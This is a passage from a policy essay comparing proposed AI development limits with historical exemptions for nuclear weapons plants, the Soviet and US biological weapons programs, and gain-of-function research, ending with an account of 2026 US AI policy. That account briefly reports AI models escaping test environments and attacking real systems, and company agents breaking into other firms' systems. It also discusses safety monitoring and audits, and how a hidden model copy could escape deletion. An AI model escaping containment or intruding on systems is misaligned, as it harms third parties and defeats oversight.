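The exemption suffered its first major defeat in a lawsuit over the Energy Department's Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In May 1983 the department admitted that the plant had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups sued under the 1976 hazardous-waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. The department argued that the law did not cover activities under the Atomic Energy Act, and that complying would force it to disclose secrets.

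While the case was pending, the Justice Department took a narrower position in a legal opinion. It thought the Energy Department could escape particular requirements, for example if they conflicted with the secrecy of weapons information or stopped work that Congress had authorized. In 1984 the federal court ruled that the hazardous-waste law applied to Y-12. GAO later wrote that, until the lawsuit, the Energy Department and its predecessors had paid little attention to the environmental consequences of their work.

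Even when a law applied to the plants, EPA had little power to enforce it against the Energy Department, because the Justice Department maintained that one part of the executive branch could not sue another. State governments did not face this obstacle, and in 1986 Ohio sued over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald and asked for fines.

The case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Energy v. Ohio*. The department conceded that it needed permits, and that a court could order it to stop polluting and fine it until it obeyed. It denied that a state could fine it for past violations. Sovereign immunity protects the federal government from such fines unless Congress has clearly agreed to them. The Court sided with the department in April 1992, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw.

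This distinction could save a polluter a lot of money. Suppose a plant saves $10 million a year by ignoring the law, and a state obtains a court order after five years. If the plant then complies, it keeps the $50 million and pays no fine. The Court answered that fines for disobeying an order can be just as heavy as fines for past violations, so a federal agency could not ignore the law indefinitely. That is true of a factory that pollutes for decades, but an illegal AI training run may take only a few months and could be over before a judge ordered anyone to stop it.

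The ruling also shows that Congress has to word a law precisely to bind federal agencies. The two pollution laws in the case named the United States as a "person" whom citizens could sue, but the Court held that this did not make it a "person" liable to fines for past violations. If Congress amended the Sanders and Casar bill on superintelligence to name federal agencies, it would also have to specify which penalties they faced.

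Congress responded to the Court's ruling in less than six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, signed on October 6, 1992, which let states and EPA fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous-waste law. EPA interpreted it as covering any violation, single or repeated, but not violations that predated the Act. Agency employees could face criminal penalties, though the agencies themselves remained immune.

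The Energy Department obtained a concession for mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-386* (1992) delayed by three years any fines for storing this waste illegally. After that, the department stayed immune as long as it followed an approved cleanup plan and an order requiring it to do so. The department had nowhere to send much of this waste, so immediate fines would have punished it for a problem it could not quickly fix. The 1992 law also left the Clean Water Act unchanged, so the Ohio ruling still protects federal agencies from state fines for past water pollution.

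According to FedCenter, a federal environmental website, the Act improved compliance at federal facilities, which had been poor. The end of the Cold War probably helped too, because several weapons plants had stopped production and were creating less new waste.

Secrecy could still block enforcement of the hazardous-waste law. The law lets the President exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if the exemption is in the "paramount interest" of the country. President Clinton used this power in 1995 for a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste there. He exempted the base only from disclosing classified information, but the courts dismissed the workers' main case to protect state secrets.

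| Subject | Private reactor company after 1974 | Weapons plants in 1980 | Weapons plants after 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | NRC | Energy Department | Energy Department, with an outside advisory board |
| Worker safety | Mainly OSHA, with the NRC for radiation | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Hazardous chemical waste | EPA and states | Energy Department, by its own reading of the law | EPA and states, with power to fine |
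| Radioactive discharges to water | NRC | Energy Department | Energy Department |

### Why full outside regulation failed in the 1990s

By 1993 the Energy Department itself wanted to give up some of its exemption. Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she would ask for OSHA to regulate worker safety. In February 1994 four members of the House introduced a bill that would have required the department's new weapons and research facilities to get NRC licences. One subcommittee held hearings, but the bill never left committee and nobody introduced a Senate version.

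O'Leary then appointed an advisory committee, which reported in December 1995 that the contamination and the cost of cleaning it up were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". The committee found that the department had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny, and recommended outside regulation of almost all aspects of safety. The department endorsed a ten-year transition and promised a bill, but never submitted one. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, started a trial in which the NRC and OSHA would simulate regulation at a few sites. Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, abandoned the whole plan in February 1999.

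Opponents of regulating the plants mainly argued that it would endanger national security. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998), the advisory board for the weapons plants, warned that opponents of nuclear weapons could use licensing hearings and court appeals to delay new facilities for years, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could stop work ordered by the President and Congress by refusing a licence. The Board also thought that fines would merely take money from safety and cleanup.

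These are serious objections to ordinary NRC licensing, with its public hearings, but they are weaker objections to outside inspection in general. Congress could have designed a faster procedure with closed hearings. The advisory committee had already proposed leaving the safety of nuclear explosives with the department. The Board also had an interest in the outcome, because the department's preferred plan would have abolished it after ten years.

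The department's staff estimated the transition would cost $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion. Even doubled to allow for inflation, the higher figure is less than 3% of today's cleanup liability. This suggests that outside regulation in the 1950s could have saved money if it had prevented even a small part of the damage. It doesn't show that regulation in the 1990s would have paid for itself, since most of the contamination was already in the ground.

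According to a GAO official (Jones 1999, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*), the department also exaggerated some of the costs. It said that dismantling two old particle accelerators at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory might cost $75 million. The laboratory had always planned to dismantle them, and had more recently estimated the cost at about half that. At Oak Ridge, the department included $4 million for radiation alarms, although the NRC had said it would probably waive the requirement for them.

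The trial went fairly well. The NRC concluded that it could license the Berkeley and Oak Ridge facilities immediately. OSHA found 75 violations in a simulated inspection at Oak Ridge and classed 54 of them as serious. But none of the trial sites was a defense facility, as the NRC's chairman acknowledged (Dicus (1999), in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*). The trial therefore could not settle the objection that outside regulation would threaten secrecy and cause delays at weapons plants.

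No one with the power to make the change wanted it enough to overcome these objections. The NRC said it could do the job with more money and staff but was not seeking it. The congressional committees responsible for defense had ignored the 1994 bill. By June 2002 the department called its position "neutral" and wanted another study, according to GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002). The department still regulates nuclear and worker safety at its weapons plants.

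### Exemption without displacement

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could push very little private work into the state, because there was almost no private nuclear industry at the time. The government had built its plants during the war to make a bomb, and it expanded them afterwards because it feared the Soviet Union.

Stricter civilian regulation after 1974 did not enlarge the weapons complex. A utility that failed to get an NRC licence could not move its reactor to Hanford, because the government wanted plutonium for warheads and the utility wanted to sell electricity. The weapons plants are therefore better evidence about *h*, the relative danger of state work, than about *L*, the leakage rate. They still cannot be used to estimate a value for *h*, because there was no private company making plutonium for bombs under outside regulation to compare them with.

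A recent change in civilian nuclear policy is a closer example of displacement. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to create a pilot program in which private companies could build and test reactors under the department's authority, without an NRC licence. By August the department had chosen 11 projects. The companies keep their own engineers and designs and gain a faster route to a working reactor. The program shows that companies will move a project under a government department when that department offers quicker approval than the regulator. It is not evidence that strict rules push research into secret programs, because this is civilian work that the government set out to attract.

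AI resembles this pilot program more than it does the early weapons complex, because the leading work began in companies. A limit would stop existing private research, and the military could use much the same models that companies sell to the public. The lack of displacement in the nuclear case therefore does not show that limits on AI developers would push little research into state programs.

Because the companies have a head start, legislators can also write rules for AI research while most of it is still outside government, which they could not do for nuclear weapons work in 1946. They can make those rules continue to apply when a company takes a defense contract. At Rocky Flats, by contrast, private operators worked under the government's exemption from the first day.

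Outsiders would find it harder to detect violations in AI than they did at the nuclear plants. Pollution spread beyond the plants, so Ohio could measure it and Colorado homeowners could sue. Courthouse News' *$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant* reports that Dow and Rockwell agreed to pay about 15,000 property owners $375 million after 26 years in court. An illegal training run in a classified data center would not contaminate the groundwater, and neighbors might notice only its demand for electricity.

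## State biological programs under research limits and treaty bans

Biological weapons research is nearly as easy to hide as an AI training run. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and satellite images can't show which purpose a tank serves. Governments have tried to restrict dangerous biology through treaties, presidential orders and rules on civilian science.

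### The Soviet program and the 1972 treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germ weapons in war, but not their development. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union treated it as a promise not to use such weapons first, and developed them. Its program began in about 1928. By the late 1960s the program was producing so little that military commanders reportedly considered closing it (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

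In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, and Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty. The British draft included a ban on research and a right to inspect sites. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to Congress. The three countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

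The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The new program would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organization that looked civilian but secretly reported to a military directorate. The country's existing large industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes gave Biopreparat a believable cover.

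Together, Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health had 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories stood ready for war and, within a year of an order, could have begun producing germ weapons by the thousands of tons. Staff numbers are much less certain. A review quoted in the bookseller Abbey's listing for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a figure of up to 65,000 people from 1928 to 1992.

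In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over nearby districts and six villages. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident but had no right under the treaty to inspect the plant. The Soviet military closed the plant soon afterwards and moved production to Kazakhstan.

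The West did not learn how large the Soviet program was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its laboratories, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for 14 years. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to stop as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the program existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

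Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program existed and promised to end it, but he left the officers who ran it in their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories. Negotiations over the visits collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

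### Why the Soviet Union expanded its program

Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West and thought only the military would pay for it. He supposedly said that the Party would not fund ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. His ally Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, needed a reason to keep it open. The military also wanted to copy any new American technology, and feared war with both the United States and China.

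This account is plausible but mostly second-hand. The documents on the decision are still secret, and the scientists who later gave interviews did not have high enough clearances to know how the leadership made that decision.

None of these motives depended on the treaty. The leadership approved the expansion before signing the treaty, and there were no private weapons developers whose work the state could have taken over. The treaty therefore probably did not cause the expansion, though it failed to stop it.

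The treaty may still have made the program more attractive. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Soviet planners valued weapons that their enemies didn't know about and so couldn't defend against. A country that thinks its rivals have disarmed has less reason to stockpile vaccines, which makes a secret arsenal more useful to a country that cheats. An AI treaty would create a similar temptation, since a secret program gains more of an advantage when everyone else has stopped. No known document shows that this reasoning influenced the Soviet decision.

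Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons program helped the Soviet officers who thought germ weapons were useless, but many Soviet officials didn't believe the program had ended. The KGB told weapons scientists that Washington had closed its military laboratories and secretly moved the work to universities and companies. The false belief that a limit had merely displaced the research helped to justify the Soviet Union's own weapons program. If the United States restricted AI companies but exempted classified laboratories, Chinese officials would have better grounds for the same suspicion.

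American intelligence made the problem worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the germ weapons program had secretly continued. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the deception had ended by the middle of that year.

In their 2012 history of the Soviet program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the false reports may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the reports increased anthrax production within a program that would have grown anyway.

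### The American renunciation and the CIA's poison

Nixon gave up germ weapons though no treaty required it. His government had concluded that they had little military value, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, and part of Fort Detrick, its main biological laboratory, became a cancer research center. A state can evidently bind its own military without a treaty or inspectors. But this was an easy case because the military hardly valued these weapons, whereas governments expect much more from advanced AI.

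Even so, one small CIA office did not comply. The agency had kept its own store of germs and toxins at Fort Detrick under a secret project that began in 1952. Testimony in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate investigation, describes what happened to the store.

In February 1970 Nathan Gordon, the chemist who ran the CIA branch responsible for the stockpile, drafted a memo offering the agency's director the option of moving it to a private laboratory. Gordon's superior, Sidney Gottlieb, decided against the move and never sent the memo. Gordon told Fort Detrick that the project was over. Some days later an Army employee called to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its five grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon's team said yes and locked the toxin in a freezer in Washington without telling anyone above them.

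The delivery totaled about 11 grams and turned out to include some of the Army's own supply. A CIA official told the senators that this amount was enough to kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it.

Gordon defended the decision by saying that his team considered the toxin a chemical and that he thought the order applied only to the Defense Department. But Nixon's February order named toxins, and the White House had also sent its instructions to the CIA's director. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, accepted that keeping the toxin violated the order. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, the storeroom also held other poisons that officials considered exempt because nobody meant to use them as general weapons of war.

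Gordon's team also thought the toxin was too valuable to destroy because it was so hard to make. Officials told to delete an AI model that had cost billions of dollars to train would feel the same reluctance, and a copy would be easier to hide than a freezer of toxin. The toxin sat unused for five years, but a hidden model could start doing research as soon as someone ran it on enough chips.

The CIA discovered the toxin in May 1975, after Colby had repeatedly told staff to report questionable past activities. Ordinary supervision had missed it, and only two or three CIA officers at a time had been cleared to know about the project. The senators could find no written order within the agency to destroy its stocks. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, remembered giving clear instructions, but Gordon said he never received an order to search for and destroy the agency's biological agents.

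The CIA's violation was tiny compared with the arsenal the Army destroyed, and there is no evidence that Nixon or Helms approved it. Nixon's order therefore ended almost all of the program, though a few officials evaded it.

The bigger gap in the American ban was the legal exemption for defensive research. The treaty also allows such research, so a laboratory can study dangerous germs to protect people from them. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain made by Russian scientists. Officials called the projects defensive, but some arms control experts thought that building the bomblet violated the treaty. An AI limit with a similar exemption would invite the same dispute, because a military could describe a model that breaks into computers as a way to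 test its own defenses.

### Limits on civilian biology

The clearest example of a security institution sheltering restricted biology comes from the Soviet Union before 1965. Stalin and Khrushchev supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state suppressed research that contradicted him. Some directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretenses, and physicists who built bombs could evidently protect colleagues whose work was forbidden elsewhere. The Institute of Molecular Genetics, later a leading center, grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which had led the Soviet bomb project.

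This was a kind of displacement, but it preserved only a small part of the field. According to Zilinskas, most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s. The leakage rate was therefore probably low. The atomic institute was also sheltering ordinary genetics, for which it had no military need at the time. A military that wanted the restricted research for itself would probably have taken in far more of it.

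In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the dangers. Many of these experiments resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned the riskiest experiments and required secure laboratories for others.

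The guidelines directly bound researchers who took NIH money. Other federal agencies, including the Defense Department, agreed to follow them, and many companies complied voluntarily. Defense laboratories were therefore covered in practice, though no independent regulator inspected them.

The Pentagon greatly increased its recombinant DNA research after 1980, when NIH had already relaxed many of its guidelines. If the guidelines had pushed this work into defense laboratories, the growth should have come in the late 1970s, when the rules were strictest. Officials justified the new research by citing the Soviet threat. Soviet weapons scientists did use recombinant DNA while Western biologists were being cautious, but their government had approved the program about two and a half years before Berg's appeal.

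The next major pause came in October 2014, when the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. The pause applied to funding from every federal department, so it covered defense laboratories. But the head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

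NIH stopped 21 projects and later let 10 continue. There is no public evidence that any of the other 11 moved to a defense laboratory, but this is too small a sample to tell us much about how a large industry would respond. The researchers could also apply for an exception or switch to safer experiments, and defense laboratories needed an exception too.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such research. The White House had recommended that other departments adopt similar reviews, but none is known to have done so. So for several years, a defense laboratory may have faced weaker published rules than a university that relied on NIH grants.

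A broader policy for federally funded research was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, as Lathrop GPM's *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research* explains.

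An Army laboratory runs on federal money, so the suspension appears to apply to it. Agencies can make exceptions but must report them to the White House science office. If an exception concerned classified work, the public might never learn of it. There is no public evidence that this order has moved research into defense laboratories either.

These funding rules restrict the state's own spending but leave privately funded laboratories free, which is the opposite of the gap in the AI bills in Congress. Any research they displace would therefore tend to move from government to private funding. The 2025 order tries to address this by also seeking controls on research without federal funding, according to George Mason University's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research, Executive Order 14292* (2025).

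Congress could restrict AI companies directly and also forbid every federal department to spend money on having AI systems autonomously train their successors. The spending ban would apply to a weapons laboratory and its contractors, whether or not the laboratory legally counted as a "developer" or a "person". The ban would still need a narrow rule on exceptions, and someone with access to classified budgets would have to check that departments complied.

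## Whether warnings about AI danger bring state control

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe may unintentionally persuade officials that it is powerful enough to be worth controlling. Yuri Ovchinnikov won support for Soviet biology by telling the leadership what it could do for the military. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said in June 2026 that alarming talk about the technology invites nationalization. Bostrom has a similar worry about campaigns for a pause.

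If they are right, a campaign for a limit could enlarge state programs even if the limit never became law. Let p be the chance that the campaign succeeds, and let S be the state research that its warnings provoke whether or not it does:

expected net reduction in danger = pR(1 − Lh) − Sh

If R is 80, L is 0.25 and h is 2, a limit that passes reduces the danger by 40 units, so a campaign with a one in four chance of success has an expected benefit of 10 units. That benefit would disappear if the campaign's warnings alone led the state to add 5 units of research, each twice as dangerous as private work.

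### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization is the political process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority claims that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, usually their country. If the audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the claim, the government can do things the normal rules would prevent, such as seizing property or spending money in secret. If the audience rejects it, the issue stays in ordinary politics.

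For example, an intelligence chief might tell Congress that a rival is about to build superintelligence. If Congress believed this, it might let the President take over a company. If a consumer regulator described the same technology to Congress as a faulty product, Congress would probably pass a safety law. The theory explains why the responses differ, but it doesn't show whether the threat is real.

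The response to a warning also depends on whom the speaker wants to protect. Rival states have a reason to cooperate against a danger to all humanity, but a nation that faces a danger of its own has a reason to get ahead of the others. Buzan and Wæver later used the term "macrosecuritization" for claims of danger that reach beyond single states. Such claims often fail, as in 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built large nuclear arsenals.

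In his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Alexander Sears argued that great powers tend to put their own security ahead of humanity's when the two seem to conflict. AI was one of his cases. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng found that Beijing had presented AI as a matter of national security to win support from local governments, companies and the public. A warning that AI could kill everyone can therefore reach officials who already think about AI in national terms, and they may take it as a reason to control the technology before their enemies do.

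The political scientist Didier Bigo criticized the theory for paying too much attention to dramatic speeches. In his view, security agencies often extend their control through routine work, such as assessing risks and sharing data. An agency could gain power over AI this way without anyone declaring an emergency.

### The Manhattan Project analogy

The best-known case of a scientific warning that led to a state program is Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, in which he warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first received only $6,000 for experiments. The large program followed two years later, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the Army took charge in 1942, when the United States was at war. The warning got the government's attention, but evidence that the weapon would work and fear of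 an enemy did much more to produce the Manhattan Project. Einstein warned about a danger to one side in a war, so his letter is weak evidence of what happens when people warn about a danger to everyone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected startling new capabilities and Chinese espionage to convince officials that no startup could handle superintelligence. He thought the project would probably be a close partnership between the government and the companies, with the core researchers working in a secure facility.

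In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). It also wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The commission justified the program by competition with China, and there was no limit on companies for it to respond to.

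Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department then launched the Genesis Mission, which is not like the Manhattan Project, so officials can evidently use the analogy without following that model.

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts one parallel, which is that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone and the head of an AI company can release a model that ends up harming millions. But the model does its harm later, when some of its many users put it to malicious use, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a crash program to build the technology first would give it less.

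Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the goal of such a program in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it. The commission's reason for racing is then also a reason for China to stop the United States from winning. This argument assumes that Chinese leaders would notice the American lead in time and believe it was decisive. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would make the winner more likely to lose control of the system.

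### Five possible causes

Warnings are only one possible cause of state control. The table shows what we would expect from a government under each cause.

| Possible cause | How it would work | Likely measures |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Officials believe experts who predict a catastrophe | Controls on the dangers the experts describe, such as autonomous successor training |
| Rival states | Officials fear falling behind | More military use of AI and few restrictions on companies |
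| Demonstrated capabilities | A new model can do something useful or threatening to the military | Early access for security agencies and tests of that ability |
| Incidents | A model escapes or damages other people's systems | Incident reports, audits and rules on containment |
| Legal limits | The state takes up work that companies had to stop | Growth in state research after a limit passes |

### From Mythos to the Super Intelligence Force

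In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave access only to selected organizations. The White House then drafted an order on advanced AI, which Trump was due to sign on May 21. He rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China, as quoted in binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

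Trump signed a weaker version of the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Earlier drafts had given the government access to new models 90 days before release, and the final order reduced this to 30 days, Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to let the government examine such a model before they gave it to other trusted partners.

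The Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cyber agency were to design this framework. The order gave the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role, although several companies had already agreed to give CAISI early access. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

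A week later, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos. Over the summer, models escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. On August 5, Defense One reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had called its strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

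On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies also promised to work to stop their AI from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also signed an order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

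Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. As a result, an intelligence chief leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

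The Super Intelligence Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it agreed deadlines with the companies that had signed the accord. By December 31 each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

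### Which causes fit the sequence

Security agencies gained their leading role before Congress had passed any limit on automated AI research, so a limit can't have caused this growth in state power, and it should be counted as part of the baseline. The agencies' role also doesn't expand state research, because testing a company's model is different from training its successor, and none of these public measures sets up a state program to train one.

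Demonstrated capabilities best explain the June order. Trump signed it about two months after Mythos was announced, and the tests it created deal only with the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which had made Mythos alarming. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also linked the order to the security flaws that such models were exposing.

The accord and the Force's instructions match the summer's incidents more closely. A promise not to hack other systems and a demand for incident reports are obvious responses to models that had hacked them. Neither would have helped much against a foreign spy who stole a model, which suggests that rivalry with China was not the main concern behind these measures.

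Foreign competition encouraged the military to use more AI, as the June memorandum shows, but it also made Trump reluctant to restrain the companies. He gave China as his reason for rejecting the May draft. A government that relies on private companies to stay ahead may decide that taking control would slow them down. This weakens the argument that foreign competition leads naturally to state programs, although the government's calculation would change if a limit had already slowed the companies.

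Warnings fit the later measures less well. The employees who signed the July letter wanted help to pace automated AI development, but none of those measures slows it. Basu summarized the terms of the September accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By late October the government still had no rule requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to fill that gap with the framework DiMolfetta described.

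Earlier years also suggest that warnings alone don't bring a takeover. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The reporting rule was a civilian one, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Another statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but the White House didn't act on it. The comparison is rough, because Biden was a different kind of president and the models of 2023 were much less capable.

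We can't cleanly separate the effect of the warnings in 2026 from the effect of the models themselves, because the two arrived together, often from the same source. Anthropic built Mythos, warned people about its abilities and decided who could use it. Officials might have paid little attention to either the model or the warning alone. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone without a warning, criminals might have used it, and the government would probably have responded to the attacks instead. Years of warnings may also have led officials to see the summer's break-ins as signs of a larger danger rather than ordinary software faults.

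Domestic politics is another possible cause. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. AI executives and investors had been among the largest individual donors to a political committee supporting Trump. A voluntary accord let him respond to worried voters without imposing much on those donors. The sequence also covers only one country and one president, who changed his mind about the June order within two weeks.

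Sacks's prediction is therefore possible but unproven. He also opposes strict regulation, and fear of nationalization is a convenient reason to ask supporters of regulation to be quiet. If S is small, as the evidence so far suggests, that fear is a weak reason to stop warning people. People who speak publicly can still reduce the risk by describing AI as a danger that no country could safely control, since officials are more likely to want AI if they see it as a weapon than if they see it as a hazard.

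### Takeover or regulation

None of the measures transfers a company's shares, staff or research to the state. The June order states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, and the only penalty for breaking the accord is embarrassment. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Of the forms of oversight that make up soft nationalization, the government has mainly used the lighter ones.

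The audit rules resemble the regulation of public companies more than a weapons program. Public companies already need internal controls, outside auditors and supervisory boards. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these requirements (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*). Trump may have chosen him for that experience as much as for his control of the spy agencies. But financial auditors work under published standards and can lose their licences. No standards are yet in force for AI auditors, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

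After the June shutdown, companies may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement under the June order a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether a developer could share them with foreign governments. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company would at least know what it had to do and could appeal to a court.

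The NSA's role is the clearest example of the routine expansion Bigo described. Its director helps set the secret standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centers, which have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money, carry out independent assessments. The agencies would still make the final decision.

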